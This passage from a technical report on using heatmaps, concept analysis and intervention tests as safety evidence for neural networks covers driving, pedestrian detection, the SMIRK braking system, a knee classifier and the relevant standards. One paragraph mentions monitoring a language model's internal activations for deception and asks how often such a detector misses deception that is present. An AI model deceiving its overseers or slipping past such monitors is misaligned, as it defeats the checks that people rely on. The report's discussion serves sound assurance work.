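X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which of them the network may use. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each input by its own one or zero. The method then lets the network play with different selections and favours the inputs that went with higher scores. With 30 inputs, as in Pong, there are about 1.07 billion selections, so the method estimates the value of each input separately instead of trying every combination.

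In two control tasks, the search found the true causes and dropped the previous action after tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and dropped the digit. These results are direct evidence about which inputs the task needs, because they come from acting on those inputs.

The method needs a list of separate inputs. When the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs of one task, the average reward fell from −137 to −145. Camera images, like game screens, come as pixels, and the researchers had to train another network to turn each game screen into a list. They acknowledge that they tested the solution only in fairly simple artificial settings. For a car, the trial runs would also have to be done in a simulator, because the car will drive badly with some selections of inputs.

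Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the system's starting state and use the results to mask misleading inputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that influences the expert. They demonstrated it on two simple control systems, so it also has yet to be tested on real driving.

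### Errors that build up over time

Even a small misplaced reliance can matter when the network acts many times a second. Suppose a shadow along the kerb adds 0.0005 per metre to the steering output, which on its own would send the car round a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres. If nothing corrects the steering, the sideways drift is approximately:

drift = ½ × 0.0005 × (distance travelled)²

At 20 metres per second, the car is 0.1 metres off course after one second, 0.9 metres after three and 2.5 metres after five. A heatmap of any one image might show the shadow as a faint patch beside strongly highlighted lane markings, and a reviewer could reasonably dismiss it.

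A good network would correct the drift. PilotNet's developers trained it to do this by adding images that simulated a car in the wrong position or at the wrong angle, each with a steering command that would return the car to the centre of the lane. But this works only if the network still responds properly to the images it receives after the car has drifted. Those images depend on the network's own earlier errors, so a test set recorded by a careful human driver may contain very few like them.

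The developer can extend the intervention test to cover this by running the same simulated drive twice, once with the shadow and once without, and letting the network steer throughout. She then compares the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane in the two runs. If the shadow increases that distance by more than 0.3 metres in 12 of 200 pairs of runs, she estimates that it matters in 6% of such drives. An assessor can compare this figure with a safety limit.

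The same test works for driving models that generate text explanations of their actions. If the explanation is "slowing for the pedestrian", the developer can remove the pedestrian from the simulated scene and run it again. If the car slows just as much, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, because something else in the scene, such as the car in front, was enough to make the car slow.

### Body parts as evidence for a pedestrian detector

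Pedestrian detection is a more natural subject for concept analysis than steering, because a pedestrian has parts that people can name. Researchers at the automotive supplier Continental worked out where such evidence would go in a safety argument. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, propose a GSN template that includes these goals:

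- The network performs safely on a representative test set.
- The network is robust.
- The network uses the correct concepts and relations.

The goal about concepts has two subgoals, that the network "uses essential concepts" and that it "applies sensible reasoning". Schwalbe and Schels list heatmaps and pictures of learned features as possible evidence for the first, but consider these methods qualitative. They offer concept analysis to provide a quantitative measure.

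They also want to use the concepts to write rules that software can check, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". If the network breaks a rule, the developer retrains it with counterexamples or adds a penalty to the training loss. This goes further than a heatmap review, which doesn't give the developer a rule to enforce.

Their experiment was much more modest than the template. They tested whether the activations of a small network, which recognised 15 kinds of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy, showed where the digits on speed-limit signs were. For the digit 3, the best training method reached an average intersection over union of 0.473, compared with at most 0.325 without a preliminary training step. They left pedestrian detection to future work.

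An overlap of less than half only weakly supports the claim that the network uses the digit. The low score could mean that the network doesn't represent the digit clearly or that the concept detector was poor. Even a higher score would show only that the digit is decodable, whereas Schwalbe and Schels's goal is that the network uses it. They mention that the output's sensitivity to a concept can be calculated, as in TCAV, but the scores they report measure only location.

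Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, then looked for body parts in three larger, standard networks, including the object detector Mask R-CNN. She asked whether the networks represented similar body parts in similar ways, and found that the representation of a body part was mostly independent of how many pixels the person took up.

Schwalbe's result makes it more reasonable to apply one concept test across a range of distances. A distant pedestrian occupies few pixels, so if the network represented "leg" differently at each size, a test passed on nearby people would be weak evidence about distant ones. The result doesn't show that the network needs the legs to detect the person. For that, the developer would need an intervention test, such as hiding the legs behind a parked car.

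In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) attached small concept models for legs, ankles, arms, wrists and eyes to a trained detector without changing the detector. Each concept model marks the pixels where it finds its body part, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Software then checks these marks against the detector's boxes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

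Take the rule "if there is a leg here, there is a person here". One common way to score such a rule is:

truth = the larger of (1 − confidence in the leg) and (confidence in the person)

If the leg model's confidence is 0.9 and the detector's confidence in a person is 0.2, the rule scores only 0.2, and a monitor could raise an alarm. This helps when the detector misses a pedestrian, because a heatmap method may then have no box to explain.

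The concept models use the detector's own internal activations. If fog or unusual clothing removes the person from those activations, the leg model will probably miss the leg too, and the rule will score well because neither the person nor the leg has been detected. The developer should therefore measure how often the monitor raises an alarm when the detector misses a pedestrian. If it catches 30 of 100 such misses, it is a useful extra check but can't replace a second sensor.

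### SMIRK: a safety argument without explanations

"Explainability First!", a position piece in the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), is about arguing the safety of neural networks in cars. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety argument for one such network, which does not explain its outputs.

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects images that look unlike the training data. The car brakes if the first network finds a pedestrian, the second accepts the image, and a few simple rules hold. The simulation is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other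 traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a process from the University of York that asks for 34 items of documentation and evidence. In place of explanations, their argument relies on:

- Measurable requirements, derived from two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not one.
- Checks that the data cover the required distances, angles, speeds and kinds of pedestrian.
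- Tests on separate images, run by engineers who had no part in developing the network.
- Separate results for groups such as children, running pedestrians and partly hidden ones.
- The safety cage.
- Runs of the whole system in the simulator.

In Burton's scheme, most of this is direct measurement, supported by measures at design time and in operation. The independent test used 208,884 images that had played no part in training:

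| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

An assessor can check these figures against the requirements, and one of them falls short. The written requirement says that 99% of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, but 2.3% of the sequences failed with the safety cage. That is more than the 1% the requirement allows, though within the 3% limit used in the results.

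The simulator runs test SMIRK's braking, which cannot be tested with single images. The detector's measured false positives include images in which it found the pedestrian but drew an inaccurate box around them. Braking would be the right response to many of these, so an error in one image is not necessarily an error by the system. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always started braking at the first opportunity, and it avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in the remaining scenarios.

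One of the two collisions needs more explanation. A pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. The short distance may not fully explain why the car barely slowed, because in the other collision it slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second with the pedestrian only 15 metres away. An assessor should ask to see when the brakes took effect.

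### What the tests leave unexplained

SMIRK's tests can substitute for explanations partly because its simulated environment is so limited. Scripts control everything that appears on the road, so the team could vary almost everything the detector would encounter. Borg and colleagues recognise that this also limits the evidence. Apart from pedestrians, the training images contained only cylinders and empty scenery, and the detector on its own then misclassified some pyramids as pedestrians. It may have learned to detect little more than an upright object on a plain background. On a real road, with signposts, trees and litter bins, nobody could script every case, so evidence about what the detector uses would be much more useful.

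The results also contain a puzzle that an explanation might help to solve. Adding the safety cage caused 2,762 more misses in the independent test, all of them within 50 metres. Here is how they divide among the three figures that the test used:

| Figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with safety cage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
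| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the increase, but the team's log of erroneous behaviour does not list him. It lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the cage's poor results at close range. As with the portable scanner, the average hides the problem, and the system meets the requirement on missed pedestrians by a wide margin.

The training images contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes and no construction workers, so the construction worker's clothing is an obvious possible cause of the extra misses. A map of where the second network reconstructs him badly could support that explanation or suggest another, such as his posture. The developer could then give him ordinary clothes in the simulator and rerun the same scenarios. If the extra misses disappear, she has found the cause and knows which images to add to the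 training data.

The fault could be worse in a moving car than the count of images suggests. SMIRK follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if the cage rejects the worker in one image, the system ignores him for the rest of the encounter, however clearly the camera sees him afterwards. The cage rejected him in a little under 4% of the images. If each image were an independent chance of 3.8%, the chance of at least one rejection in ten images, or one second of driving, would be:

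1 − 0.962¹⁰ = 32%

Successive images are similar, so the errors probably come in clusters and the true figure may be much lower. SMIRK braked for the worker in all four of his main simulator scenarios. But if it had a 32% chance of missing him each time, it would still brake in all four about 21% of the time. The team would need far more runs with the worker to show that the car reliably stops for him.

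## Writing the evidence into the argument and judging it

The SMIRK results give separate counts for each figure, so a reader can find the problem with the construction worker. A safety argument that uses explanations should be just as easy to check. The two arguments below, one bad and one better, are for the knee classifier and use invented numbers.

### A bad argument

The bad argument looks respectable:

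- G1, a goal: "The knee classifier is safe and trustworthy."
- G2, a goal under G1: "The classifier is accurate."
- Sn1, a solution for G2: "85% accuracy on held-out radiographs from both hospitals."
- G3, a goal under G1: "The classifier looks at the right part of the image."
- Sn2, a solution for G3: "Heatmaps for 50 radiographs, approved by two radiologists."

The classifier that reads only the hospital tag could produce all this evidence. It also scores 85% on held-out images. If the 50 radiographs all came from the clinic, which prints no tags, no heatmap could highlight a tag. If the developer used guided backpropagation, the maps would probably outline the bones whatever the network had learned, and the radiologists would approve them.

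Nobody could show that G3 is false, because the file doesn't define "looks at" or "the right part". It also leaves out the classifier's version, the explanation method, how the developer chose the 50 images and how many maps the radiologists rejected. An assessor therefore can't repeat the work or tell whether the developer tried four methods and kept the one with the best-looking maps. Even 5,000 heatmaps from the clinic would provide no evidence about the tag.

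### A better argument

The better argument begins with a context: "Version 3.2 of the classifier, for adult patients at the orthopaedic hospital and the clinic, with a radiologist confirming every result." The developer then replaces G3 with claims that a test could refute:

| Goal | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | "Adding or removing the tag changes the classification of fewer than 1% of radiographs at each site." | Removing the tag from 1,000 hospital radiographs changed 3 results, and adding it to 1,000 clinic radiographs changed 2 |
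| Joint | "When the classifier reports arthritis, its score depends on the joint in at least 90% of cases." | The maps goal and the faithfulness goal |
| Maps | "In at least 95% of those cases, the heatmap gives most of its attribution to the joint." | Maps for 10,000 withheld radiographs, of which 9,700 do |
| Faithfulness | "In at least 90% of cases with such a map, blurring the joint lowers the score by 0.2 or more." | Edits to 300 of the 9,700 radiographs, of which 291 behaved as predicted |
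| Search | "A search for other shortcuts found none." | The search record, and the team's success rate on planted shortcuts |

The tag goal can be supported without a heatmap. With 95% confidence, the true rates of change are below 0.8% at the hospital and below 0.7% at the clinic, so both are within the limit.

The joint goal does use heatmaps, so it needs a separate sub-argument that they are faithful. The two goals beneath it combine as follows:

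share that depends on the joint ≥ share of maps on the joint × share of those maps that edits confirm

The estimate is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94%. Allowing for sampling error in the 300 edits lowers the second factor to about 0.95 and the product to 92%, which still supports the claim. The other results of the test protocol, such as those from randomising the weights, also go under the faithfulness goal. The radiologists' approval goes under the format goal in Ward and Habli's pattern.

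The developer could have supported the joint goal without heatmaps, by editing 300 radiographs drawn from all 10,000. The maps are useful because they cover every radiograph and identify the 300 in which the joint gets little attribution. If 240 of those came from one scanner, she would know to test that scanner separately. If she has no such use for the maps, she should leave them out, because they would lengthen the argument without strengthening it.

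The process that produces the maps can also introduce errors. *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims* (Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues, 2020) proposes modelling the development life cycle as a flow of information between artefacts to find where hazardous errors could enter. The developer can do the same for her heatmaps. A script might load version 3.1 of the classifier by mistake, or place the outline of a left knee over a right one. Recording a checksum of the model file would catch the first error, and drawing a few outlines over their radiographs would catch the second.

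The argument also needs goals unrelated to explanations. Delseny and colleagues list explainability as one of seven main challenges in certifying machine learning. The others include data quality, robustness and resilience.

### Recording the objections

The developer should write the strongest objection she knows of beside each claim, together with her answer. The 2021 GSN standard has an optional extension for attaching challenges to parts of an argument, but a table is enough:

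| Goal | Strongest objection | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | The classifier may respond differently to a real tag than to a digital one | 100 knees X-rayed with and without a real tag gave the same results | Answered for the scanners used |
| Joint | The classifier may use the image's brightness at the joint, not the state of the joint | None | Open |
| Maps | The developer may have chosen the threshold after seeing the maps | The assurance team recorded it before computing them | Answered |
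| Faithfulness | Blurring any area might lower the score | Blurring an equal area elsewhere did so in 6 of 300 radiographs | Answered |
| Search | Real shortcuts may be harder to find than the planted ones | The planted ones included contrast changes | Partly open |

A useful objection describes a specific way the claim could be false even though the evidence is genuine. An objection such as "Neural networks can be biased" would be no use in this table, because no result could settle it. Someone outside the development team should write some of the objections, since the developers may have stopped noticing their own assumptions.

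An objection that remains open must have a consequence, such as a narrower claim or extra monitoring. The objection to the joint goal limits the claim to where the classifier gets its information, so nobody may cite the claim as evidence that the classifier measures joint-space narrowing. For the search goal, the hospitals could compare error rates between scanners every month, and the argument would include the name of the person who can take the classifier out of service if the rates diverge.

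### How much a clean heatmap is worth

Call a classifier sound if it relies on no shortcut and faulty if it relies on one. Call a heatmap clean if it highlights only the joint. Suppose 90% of sound classifiers would produce a clean heatmap, but so would 80% of faulty ones. These figures, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. If the assessor is 80% sure that the classifier is sound before seeing a clean map, then afterwards:

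chance that it is sound = (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 82%

The clean map has added less than two percentage points. The result is similar for an assessor who starts out more or less confident:

| Confidence before the heatmap | After a clean heatmap | After a heatmap that highlights something else |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 33% |
| 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 96% | 90% |

A clean heatmap is weak evidence because faulty classifiers produce one almost as often as sound ones do. A suspicious heatmap changes the assessor's confidence more, since faulty classifiers produce one 20% of the time and sound ones 10%. This is one reason heatmaps are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

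Ten clean maps may be only slightly stronger evidence than one, because they all come from the same classifier and the same method. If the method misses the shortcut in one image, it will probably miss it in the others too. Ten independent maps would raise the assessor's confidence from 80% to 93%, but the true figure could be close to 82%.

Choosing among methods can remove even this small gain. Suppose the developer tries four independent methods with the same error rates and puts one clean map in the file. At least one method would produce a clean map for more than 99.9% of sound classifiers and 99.8% of faulty ones, so the assessor's confidence should stay at 80%.

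An intervention test can provide much stronger evidence. If 95% of sound classifiers would pass the test and only 10% of faulty ones would, a pass raises the assessor's confidence that the classifier is sound from 80% to 97%.

To estimate such rates, a team can train trial networks with and without planted shortcuts. With 20 networks of each kind, it might get clean heatmaps from 18 of those without planted shortcuts and 16 of those with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200 networks of each kind. Few developers will train 400 networks for this, so an assessor should usually treat a clean heatmap as almost neutral evidence.

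The same reasoning applies to evidence from inside a language model. Lee and colleagues include "mechanistic" evidence among seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, but caution that researchers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms, so an argument that depends on understanding a model's components won't fully apply. If a developer reports that a detector reading the model's internal activations found no sign of deception, the assessor needs to know how often the detector misses deception when it is present. Lee and colleagues add that a supplier may update a language model without the system owner's control, in which case the evidence could describe a version no longer in use.

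### Fifteen specialists on certification

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in explainability and certification who were from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there. The interviews show how these specialists view explanations as evidence.

The interviewees had successfully used explanation methods to find faults, to check during development whether a model was plausible, and to understand their data. Other projects had failed because the intended audience couldn't understand the explanations, the experts had no time for them, or nobody knew enough to verify a correlation that a method had found. Some methods gave different results when repeated. SHAP was common because it is free and easy to run, although the interviewees knew it had been criticised. An assessor who sees SHAP scores in a safety argument should therefore ask why the developer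 chose it.

Some interviewees expected explanations to have little influence on certification, either because thresholds for measured performance are already enough or because the methods are not robust enough for complex applications. Others thought anything that finds harmful defects early belongs in certification, as one small piece of evidence beside testing and formal verification. The two views are fairly close, since the second group's successes were also in finding faults.

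Almost all of them agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. That is reasonable for explainability as a whole, because it depends on who reads the explanation. But a narrower property can be measured, as the faithfulness goal in the knee argument shows.

Two interviewees pointed out that certification has so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and has no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. Certifiers assume that a test report describes the real product. That assumption can fail for an explanation even if everyone is honest, because the method may describe the model incorrectly. Fresz and colleagues see two possible solutions, though they consider the first hardly possible with current methods. Manufacturers could guarantee that the evidence is correct, or certifiers could examine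 how it was produced, which would require expertise in explanation methods.

A heatmap can be authentic, in that the stated software produced it from the stated model, and still be wrong about what the model uses. Lee and colleagues propose a "validator" that a government body or accredited third party would use to examine a safety case, including whether its evidence is authentic, but checking authenticity would not detect this error.

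A more practical check is for the assessor to repeat some of the work. If one result in 20 were wrong, repeating 59 randomly chosen results would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. The assessor would need the model, the images and the code. Regenerating the heatmaps would catch mistakes in running the method, but only repeating the edits to the images would show whether the heatmaps are faithful.

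Another interviewee questioned the assumption in ordinary testing that one test can stand for a class of similar inputs. If a program applies one rule to every patient over 65, a test with a 70-year-old is good evidence about an 80-year-old. Nobody knows which radiographs form such a class for a neural network, because two that look alike to a radiologist may get different results. For the same reason, one faithful heatmap doesn't show that the next will be.

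These are opinions from a small group that the researchers recruited through their own networks. Fresz and colleagues expect that interviewing more people with similar expertise would not have changed the main findings, but this is hard to know because specialists from other countries or industries might have had different experiences. The warning about incorrect evidence doesn't depend on how many people gave it, however, and the failed faithfulness tests described earlier support it.

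### What the standards ask for

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts. The tag goal is one way to turn that recommendation into a test with a pass mark.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It aims to describe properties that a developer can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. According to its summary, the document focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. The developer therefore has to justify her choice of explanation method and the evidence that it works on her network.

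ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI in general. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The contents list published by Standards Australia includes "Degree of transparency and explainability" among the properties and related risk factors of AI systems. TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, so saying that a classifier "complies with TR 5469" means little.

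ISO (2025) also has a technical specification on explainability itself, ISO/IEC TS 6254. It covers topics including how to evaluate explanations and their role in verifying and validating a system. A developer could use it to plan her tests, but she would still need results from her own classifier.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, goes into more detail. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, contains nine objectives for explanations used in development and after operation. The applicant has to identify who needs an explanation, other than the end users, and what each of them needs it for. These needs should at least include:

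- strengthening the link between inputs and outputs
- detecting residual bias
- showing the absence of unintended behaviours.

The no-shortcut claim is an example of the third, and it is as hard to prove in aviation as in radiology. The applicant then documents the methods that meet each need. EASA lists saliency maps among the possible methods for image networks, but calls the list illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses.

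EASA also states that explanations are impractical without "learning assurance", its term for evidence that a team developed and tested the model properly. Under this approach, good heatmaps can't make up for poor data or missing tests.

Other objectives require the system to indicate how confident it is in its output and to check that its inputs stay within the conditions for which the applicant has shown that it works. The applicant also has to provide a way to record enough data for an investigator to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, although the system need not do the recording. For the knee classifier, the hospital would have to store each radiograph with its result and the version of the model. Without these records, nobody could later compute a heatmap for a missed diagnosis or repeat the edits.

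Assessors should note that "surrogate model" has two meanings. EASA uses the term for a fast model that approximates a more detailed simulation, such as one based on physics, whereas the extracted decision trees described earlier imitate a learned model. In both cases, the developer has to show how closely the surrogate matches the original.

A paper that EASA (2026) presented at a conference that September sets out a principle for AI-based tools used by approved organisations. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need to be qualified, or formally shown to be fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning suits explanation methods. A developer who edits the image to check every feature that a heatmap highlights can use almost any heatmap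 method. If the safety argument relies on clean heatmaps that nobody has checked, the developer has to show that the method is reliable.

EASA's newer documents are still proposals. In November 2025 it published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act. A second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. The comment period ended on 12 August.

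Some developers try to meet EASA's guidance without explanations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A table already gives the correct advice for each combination of positions, angles and other inputs, but the full-size tables are too large for aircraft computers. The researchers train a small network to reproduce the table, compare the two at every entry, and store the entries that the network gets wrong. In service, the system first checks the stored entries for the current input and uses the network only if it finds no match.

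In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the combined system gave the correct advice at every point in the table. The developer has checked the answer at each point, so nobody has to know how the networks work. These checks are stronger evidence than any explanation in this report, but they cover only the points in the table, not the values between them. They also require a table of correct answers, which could not exist for radiographs, since there are about 10³⁰ possible images of even 10 by 10 black or white pixels.

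### Medical guidance and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* makes recommendations on managing a device over its life cycle and on what to submit before marketing it. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but the life-cycle recommendations are a reason to plan from the start how the team will repeat explanation tests after each update.

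The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices such as the knee classifier.

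Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act doesn't prescribe a method for this, such as heatmaps or SHAP. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance to the authorities. The developer therefore has to explain the classifier to the hospital and give the authorities evidence that it complies, and one document is unlikely to do both well.

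### Explanations for users and evidence for assessors

Several specialists interviewed by Fresz and colleagues complained that researchers overlook how users work. Physicians typically want an explanation only in particular cases, and most users have little time for a complicated one. An assessor, however, needs a global explanation and can spend days on the evidence.

A patient's legal position is different. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only for systems in one of the Act's lists of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as employment and credit but not medical devices as such. An explanation written to satisfy this right doesn't necessarily count as safety evidence, because it describes only the system's part in one decision.

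An explanation shown to users is part of the system, so it can also cause harm. Suppose radiologists notice 70 of 100 wrong results when they see only the classifier's output, but only 55 when they also see a heatmap. The convincing heatmaps have made them less careful, and patients are worse off even if every heatmap is faithful. The developer should run this comparison before deployment, with wrong results mixed in among correct ones, and report the result under a separate goal about how radiologists use the system.

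An explanation can also be useful to an assessor but not to the person using the system. A map showing that the classifier relies on the tag would be valuable to an assessor but might only confuse a radiologist who has 50 patients to see. The right response is to correct the classifier before she uses it, instead of expecting her to notice the tag each time.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can put these questions to the developer, in roughly this order:

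1. What result would have shown this claim to be false? If the developer can't describe one, the claim needs rewriting.
2. Which version of the model, which patients and which equipment does the claim cover? Is that the version going into service?
3. Would an intervention test support the claim without any explanation?
4. Which explanation method did the team use, with what baseline and settings? Which other methods did it try, and what did they show?
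5. Who chose the images and the pass mark, and had they already seen any results?
6. Where does the argument claim that the explanation is faithful? What evidence is there besides an expert's approval?
7. How often would a faulty model have produced the same evidence? If nobody knows, treat a clean explanation as almost neutral.
8. What are the results for the worst hospital, scanner or group of patients, and how many cases do they rest on?
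9. How did the team search for shortcuts that nobody had named? How many planted ones did it find?
10. What is the strongest objection to each claim, and who wrote it? What happens if an open objection turns out to be right?
11. Can the assessor have the model, images and code, and repeat a random sample of the edits?
12. Do users catch more or fewer of the system's mistakes when they see the explanation?
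13. Which changes would make this evidence out of date? Who will notice them, and can that person stop the system?
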